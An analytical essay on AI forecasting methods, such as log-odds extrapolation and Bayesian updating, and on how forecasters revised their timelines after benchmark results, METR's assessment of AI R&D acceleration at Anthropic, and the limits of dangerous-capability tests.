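AI progress appeared to speed up in 2024, and in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend would last. Todd says his forecasts were often halfway between the old trend and the faster one, and that progress then followed the faster one.

LEAP's forecasts of time horizons look like a stronger version of this error. The experts expected the record to rise from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in a little over eight months, which means doubling about every seven months, as in METR's original long-run trend. Since 2023, horizons had doubled roughly every four months, and at that rate the record would reach about 6.4 hours by the end of the year, close to Todd's prediction of six.

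Taking the midpoint can be reasonable when a forecaster can't tell which trend will continue and has to name one number, because it limits the possible error. But it can hide what the forecaster believes. If each trend has an even chance of continuing, the result will probably be near 3.4 hours or near 6.4, and five hours is less likely than either. Giving both numbers with their probabilities would be more informative.

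The newest trend can also mislead, as it did the AI Digest participants who raised their FrontierMath forecasts too far after o3.

### Reading percentages linearly

Benchmark scores usually follow an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as they approach the maximum. A forecaster who adds the same number of percentage points every year will predict too little progress from the bottom of the curve and too much near the top.

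The usual remedy is to extrapolate the log-odds instead. For a score *s*, written as a fraction, the log-odds are

ln(*s* / (1 − *s*)).

The formula behind the Epoch Capabilities Index implies that if a model's capability rises steadily, the log-odds of its benchmark score rise linearly.

If the best model scores 2% on a benchmark in the first year and 10% in the second, a linear forecast adds eight points a year, giving 18% in the third. A forecast that is linear in log-odds gives a higher score. The log-odds of the first two scores are −3.89 and −2.20, a rise of 1.69. Adding another 1.69 gives −0.50, which converts to 1/(1 + e^0.50), or 38%.

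| Year | Linear forecast | Log-odds forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 18% | 38% |
| 4 | 26% | 77% |
| 5 | 34% | 95% |

Both forecasts use the same two scores, but by the fifth year the benchmark is saturated under one forecast and about a third solved under the other.

Todd says he had not fully appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as one from 10% to 20%. This is nearly right in log-odds, where the steps are 0.71 and 0.81. But doubling a higher score can be a much larger step. Going from 40% to 80% is a step of 1.79, and a score above 50% can't double.

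Measuring errors in log-odds also changes how the AI Digest forecasts compare. The median forecast was 13 percentage points too low on OSWorld and 7 too high on SWE-bench Verified. In log-odds, the two errors are almost equal, at 0.57 and 0.55, because that scale gives more weight to each point near 100%, where gains are harder. Cybench is still the largest miss, at about 1.0.

The method is unreliable when the first scores are very low. If the benchmark in the example has 100 questions, the first year's 2% is two correct answers. With one correct answer instead, the forecast for the third year would be 55%, and with three it would be 29%. Forecasters should therefore wait for scores above a few percent, or fit the line to several models' results.

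The log-odds line also always approaches 100%, so if the answer key contains errors, the forecaster should first divide each score by the highest score a perfect model could get. But in 2025 nobody knew how far below 100% that maximum was for FrontierMath.

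## How forecasters and researchers revise after a result

After a surprising result, a forecaster can move the dates of later milestones, change the method used to set those dates, or change the milestone or the test for it. Suppose she predicted that AI would score 90% on the invented chemistry test in 2032, but it did so in 2027. She might bring forward her date for an AI that can run a laboratory. She might stop extrapolating test scores and instead count the experiments that chemists hand over to AI. Or she might decide that the test never measured chemistry. Any of these responses can be sensible, but only the last lets her dismiss the result as unimportant.

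### Christiano's planned update

In the 2022 post that recorded his bet with Yudkowsky, Christiano also wrote down how he would change his mind if he lost. An AI gold medal at the IMO might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%. (Transformative AI usually means AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did.)

In odds, 25% is 1 to 3 and 40% is 2 to 3, so the medal would double the odds, a Bayes factor of 2. This implies that gold was twice as likely in a world where transformative AI arrives by 2040 as in one where it doesn't. Since Christiano gave gold an 8% chance overall, the two chances are 12.8% and 6.4%.

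The plan also implies a small change in the other direction if no AI won gold. A forecaster's current probability should equal the average of the values it might move to, weighted by how likely each one is. With an 8% chance of moving to 40%, Christiano's probability after four years without a gold should be

(0.25 − 0.08 × 0.40) / 0.92 = 0.237,

or 23.7%. Someone who would go up to 40% after a gold but stay at 25% without one should already be at about 26%.

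Christiano added that he would revise somewhat less if an AI won gold in only some of the years and couldn't solve the hardest problems. That happened in 2025, so under his plan the figure would be a little below 40%.

By November 2026 Christiano had gone much further. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the host's summary of his view: if nobody slows down, there is a one-in-three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year. One medal can't account for that change, and Christiano never meant his plan to cover everything else that might happen in four years. But he had said in advance what a gold medal would mean to him, which made it hard to dismiss one afterwards.

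### Cotra's forecast for the end of 2026

On 14 January 2026, Cotra predicted the longest 50% time horizon that METR would measure on software tasks by the end of the year. The record at the time was about five hours. Horizons had been doubling a little less than twice a year, and at that rate the record would reach somewhat under 20 hours by year-end. Cotra raised this to a median of 24 hours because the recent trend might be faster, and gave 15 and 40 hours as the 20th and 80th percentiles.

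Seven weeks later, Cotra called the forecast much too conservative. Claude Opus 4.6 already had an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours, so one doubling in the remaining ten months would reach the forecast's median. Cotra knew the estimate was rough, but no longer found it plausible that AI would still fail half the time at 24-hour tasks in December, and raised the guess for the time horizon to over 100 hours.

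Going from 12 hours to 100 in ten months requires a doubling every 3.3 months. At the four-month doubling time of the previous few years, the horizon would reach about 68 hours. Cotra's new guess therefore required something more than the existing trend, such as a further acceleration or a true horizon above 12 hours for Opus 4.6.

In November, METR estimated that the best public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours. That is close to Cotra's January median and about a quarter of the March guess, but METR used a new suite with harder tasks, while the March guess was about tasks like those in the old suite. Cotra had warned that METR might struggle to make enough new tasks like the old ones. The March revision was a mistake if Opus 4.6, which had a 12-hour horizon on the old suite, has the same horizon on the new one. The revision was right if Opus 4.6 has only a three-hour horizon on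 the new suite, because the best models would then have improved ninefold since February, to about 108 hours on the old scale.

Cotra had also made ten predictions about particular feats, such as playing a video game as well as a ten-year-old. In August, Cotra reviewed them and judged that AI was reaching such milestones 30–50% faster than predicted, but did not automatically raise the probability of more extreme milestones, such as the automation of AI research. Cotra had chosen the ten feats partly because they were easy to specify. Such tasks also tend to be easier for AI, so forecasts that were too slow for them may still be about right for other tasks.

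### Four forecasts from the AI Futures Project

The AI Futures Project revised its forecast dates three times in the year after it published its AI Futures Model, and changed its method during that time. The table gives the median dates of two of its forecasters. The Automated Coder milestone is reached when a company would rather give up its human programmers than its AI, and the Superhuman AI Researcher milestone is reached when it would rather give up its human researchers than its AI.

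| Published | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | Time horizons |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid 2028 | Mid 2030 | Time horizons, new suite |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 | Coding speed-up, time horizons, revenue |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | 2027 | METR's assessment of Anthropic |

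The AI Futures Project's December dates were later than those in its *AI 2027* scenario. In April, the group moved them earlier, partly because new models had followed the fast trend and partly because METR's new suite showed faster growth. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5.

Kokotajlo cut the required horizon from three years to one based on a judgement about the milestone, not a measurement. The cut removes about 1.6 doublings (log₂ 3). At four months per doubling, that is about six months, roughly a third of the shift in his median.

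By August the group wanted a method that didn't depend on guessing the required horizon. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* prefers coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so the group's simplest model assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. If today's uplift is *U*, the Automated Coder needs *V*, and uplift minus 1 doubles every *d* months, the wait is

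*d* × log₂((*V* − 1) / (*U* − 1)).

Kokotajlo's central estimates were an uplift of 2 today, an uplift of 20 at the Automated Coder milestone, and a doubling time of five months. These give 5 × log₂ 19, or about 21 months, which puts the milestone in May 2028. His overall median, which also drew on the group's fuller model, was six months earlier.

The estimate of today's uplift is the forecast's weak point. A METR trial had found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, while Anthropic's staff estimated their own at 4 in an internal survey. The same formula gives May 2029 with an uplift of 1.2 and September 2027 with an uplift of 4.

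Staff probably overestimate how much AI helps them. The group replies that a constant bias wouldn't affect the growth rate, and the staff's figures had risen from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. That is a fair point about the doubling time, but the starting level also matters and accounts for the 20 months between the two dates.

Kokotajlo got similar dates from coding uplift, time horizons and revenue. This agreement suggests that the group did not change methods to avoid an unwelcome answer. It is weaker evidence that the dates are right, because he chose the inputs for all three methods.

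### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The last revision followed METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company. METR interviewed around 15 Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing, staffing and AI use. It took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

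METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which includes unreleased models. Since October 2025, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). If the index's points are comparable, a year at that rate brings nearly as much progress as two years did before. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis, and drops to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration.

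METR offers two possible explanations for the drop to 1.4. The scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, or other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks. If the earlier scores were too low, the estimate for Anthropic may be too high.

Anthropic's redactions included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. The company also called off a planned check of how it divides its computing between safety and capabilities, before METR had reached any conclusion. Forecasters outside the company therefore had to rely on METR's judgment when revising their forecasts. METR's access and independence give its judgment considerable weight, but it also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so the redacted pages do not necessarily contain proof.

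How much people revised their views depended on what they had expected. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. Mowshowitz was less surprised, because Anthropic's September report on Claude Opus 5.5 had already estimated a factor of at least 1.5. He thinks the internal models rule out a single jump with otherwise unchanged progress, though the public models alone could fit that explanation.

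Doubling the pace of AI progress may take much more than twice as much research labour. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that AI capability grows through more training compute and better methods. Suppose each used to contribute half of the growth. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, methods must improve three times as fast for total progress to double. Improving methods takes labour and computing for experiments. If the two matter equally, tripling the pace of improvement takes nine times (3²) as much labour.

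Cotra's range is four to nine times at the start of the speed-up. Cotra suggests that about ten times may be needed by now, because researchers use up the easier ideas first. That is close to the 12 times that Anthropic's staff informally report.

This calculation magnifies any error in METR's estimate. On the same assumptions, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find, the bottom of METR's plausible range (1.3) requires 2.6 times as much labour and the top (3) requires 25 times as much. The match with the staff's reports is therefore less impressive than it looks.

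Lifland and colleagues brought their forecast dates forward sharply. In August, Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive of the three, gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 or more in November. All the authors now think a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. Less than three months earlier, Lifland had forecast 2030 for automated coding, which is an easier milestone.

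If a forecaster's model gave less than a 4% chance to a result that then occurred, the forecaster should doubt the model as well as its dates. Lifland and colleagues looked for what had gone wrong but reached no firm conclusion. They kept only the model's simulations that matched METR's estimate, and the median date for the Superhuman AI Researcher in those simulations was February 2027. That date deserves little weight because it comes from rare simulations by a model that had just failed.

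Their simpler extrapolations avoid this problem and mostly give dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. But several of them use figures from Anthropic, so they aren't independent of each other. The case for 2027 depends heavily on whether Anthropic's recent acceleration is real and will continue.

### Patel and Erdil

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel also changed his mind that month. Earlier in the year he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

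METR's assessment was one reason for the revision. Patel also cites Anthropic's figure that Claude led more than 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. But the most important influence was mathematics, where AI went from barely solving school competition problems to solving a Millennium Prize problem in about two years.

He thinks AI research will follow because it depends even more on well-defined problems. Mathematicians value a proof largely for the understanding it brings, while AI companies are content with a method that makes training cheaper, even if no one understands why. A machine that works through long lists of unglamorous ideas is therefore more useful to AI companies than to mathematicians.

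Patel's example is the transformer, the design behind today's language models. A friend of his who works in AI argues that people could have invented it two years earlier by combining known ideas. That may be true, but it is easier to identify the right ideas after someone has combined them.

In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) responds to a reader who uses AI at work every day and objects that he sees nothing like this. Patel grants that models lack basic learning abilities and that this makes them less productive. His forecast therefore requires AI research to be easier to automate than much ordinary office work.

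Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has a median forecast of 2040 for full automation. In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, he says he disagrees with Kokotajlo mainly about a "software-only singularity", in which AI improves AI research so much that progress becomes explosive even with a fixed supply of computing power. Erdil gives this a 10–20% chance within three years because he finds the evidence insufficient. METR's estimate of a doubling in pace is compatible with both a feedback loop that keeps growing and one that soon runs out, so it doesn't resolve the disagreement.

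Differing definitions partly explain the gap between 2030 and 2040. "Full automation" may include physical work, and researchers surveyed by AI Impacts gave much later dates for automating every occupation than for automating every task.

On a more comparable question, Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. Going from 20% to 50% takes a Bayes factor of 4, or two independent pieces of evidence, each as strong as Christiano thought an IMO gold medal would be.

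For 2027, Erdil expects AI that can beat any game on Steam, the online games store, and robots that can fold laundry at roughly human speed. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence. If only Erdil's predictions come true, Kokotajlo will have more to revise.

### The AI effect and moving the goalposts

Once a machine can do something, people tend to stop regarding it as a sign of intelligence. Researchers call this the AI effect. Chess, for instance, was once a favourite example of thinking, but few people now regard a chess program as intelligent.

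A related complaint is that sceptics replace each standard that AI meets with a harder one. The complaint is sometimes justified, but people usually choose a milestone because they believe it indicates something else, and they can be wrong about that. To judge whether a revision is fair, it helps to ask whether the person stated the old criterion in advance, what they expected it to predict, and whether that happened.

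In his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, Douglas Hofstadter predicted that any program able to beat everyone at chess would be generally intelligent. Deep Blue later beat Kasparov, but it could only play chess. It was fair to stop treating chess as a sign of general intelligence, as long as people also recorded that the forecast had been wrong.

Christiano said in advance that an AI winning an IMO gold medal would be evidence of faster progress towards powerful AI. Within about 14 months of the first gold-level scores, AI had solved a Millennium Prize problem. Transformative AI has not arrived so far, but AI has become much better at mathematics. Anyone who thought in 2022 that a gold medal would be significant would therefore need a good reason to dismiss it now. Epoch AI argued that the 2025 medals showed little because of that year's unusual mix of problems, so it was not moving the goalposts.

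The philosopher Toby Ord has argued that mathematics is more than proof, and that there is very little evidence that AI can "ask powerful questions or find profound new fields of mathematical enquiry". Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without these abilities. Both claims can be true. Great human mathematicians often have these abilities as well as skill at proof, so people may have taken proof as a sign of the others, and Ord can fairly point out that AI hasn't shown them. He also grants that AI is starting to automate proof, so he is adding a criterion rather than replacing the old one. But "profound" is vague, and mathematicians may need decades to recognise an important new field. The criterion would be more useful if people could check it within a few years.

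People can also make a milestone easier to meet after seeing the result. In January, Cotra predicted that AI would not write a paper good enough for a top mathematics or computer science venue in 2026. By August, AI had settled more than a dozen open questions, but several people doubted that it could explain the work well enough to write the papers itself. Cotra, who had been thinking mainly of the mathematics, called the prediction ambiguous but "beaten in spirit". This is a reasonable way to report the result because it separates the original wording from the intended meaning, though a bet on the same prediction would still have to follow the wording.

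### Are tests of what AI cannot do running out?

AI companies' safety policies need tests that set an upper bound on a model's abilities. If a model fails at tasks much easier than a real cyberattack, the company has some reason to believe that the model can't carry one out. Once the model passes them all, the test no longer supports that conclusion, but it doesn't prove that the model is dangerous either, because a real attack may be much harder.

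METR's estimates became less precise again soon after it added long tasks to its suite. METR (2026) reported in January that the new tasks had lowered the upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5 from 4.4 to 2.3 times its estimated horizon. Opus 4.6 came out the next month, with an upper limit 5.5 times its estimate. One METR researcher predicted this spring that, if progress continued at the same rate, by mid-2027 no benchmark from 2026 or earlier would be able to rule out dangerous abilities in the best models.

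Researchers can respond by building harder tests, as METR did in November. This works for a while, but human baselines are expensive for tasks that take people several days, and models may saturate a test before its builders finish it.

Another response is to measure how much AI helps people with real work. METR's trials of software developers did this by allowing AI on some tasks and forbidding it on others. But the method worked less well as AI became more useful, because developers held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. One said he avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him 20.

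Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would take ten hours each without AI, and AI cuts five of them to one hour each but doesn't help with the others. The true speed-up is 100/55, or about 1.8. If the developer leaves out the five tasks that AI makes easy, the trial shows no speed-up. This bias makes AI look less capable than it is, so the trial's estimate can't be treated as an upper bound.

Companies can also ask their own experts. After Opus 4.6 saturated the relevant tests, Anthropic asked 16 of its researchers whether the model could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher, and all 16 said no. Even if they had been chosen at random, that result would be consistent, at the 95% confidence level, with up to 17% of their colleagues disagreeing. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that the staff survey provided little evidence about the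 level of risk, partly because of its small sample and the framing of its questions.

Independent assessors can examine evidence that companies won't publish. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold, which no public benchmark could have shown. But because of redactions, the public has to trust the assessor, who depends on the company for access. Bot Mutiny reports that METR itself acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

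Unsolved problems can also serve as tests, since their answers can't be in the training data. Each can be used only once, because a published solution may end up in the training data of later models. Researchers can still compare several models by giving them all a new batch on the same day. This is a good way to tell whether models are improving, but a model that fails could still be dangerous, because it might be able to attack a computer network without being able to solve a famous conjecture.

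AI still can't do many things. The best models fall short of Epoch AI's standard for employees, and in August Cotra saw no sign that an AI could organise a wedding for 100 guests by itself. These failures are a good reason to doubt that AI is about to take over every job, but they are less reassuring about cyberattacks, where models have improved much faster and the results are easy to check.

People who search for upper bounds also assume that they can find a reassuring answer. Once a model has a dangerous ability, an accurate test will show that it does, and a harder test won't help. A company that can't tell whether its model has reached that point can still take the precautions its policy requires for a dangerous model.
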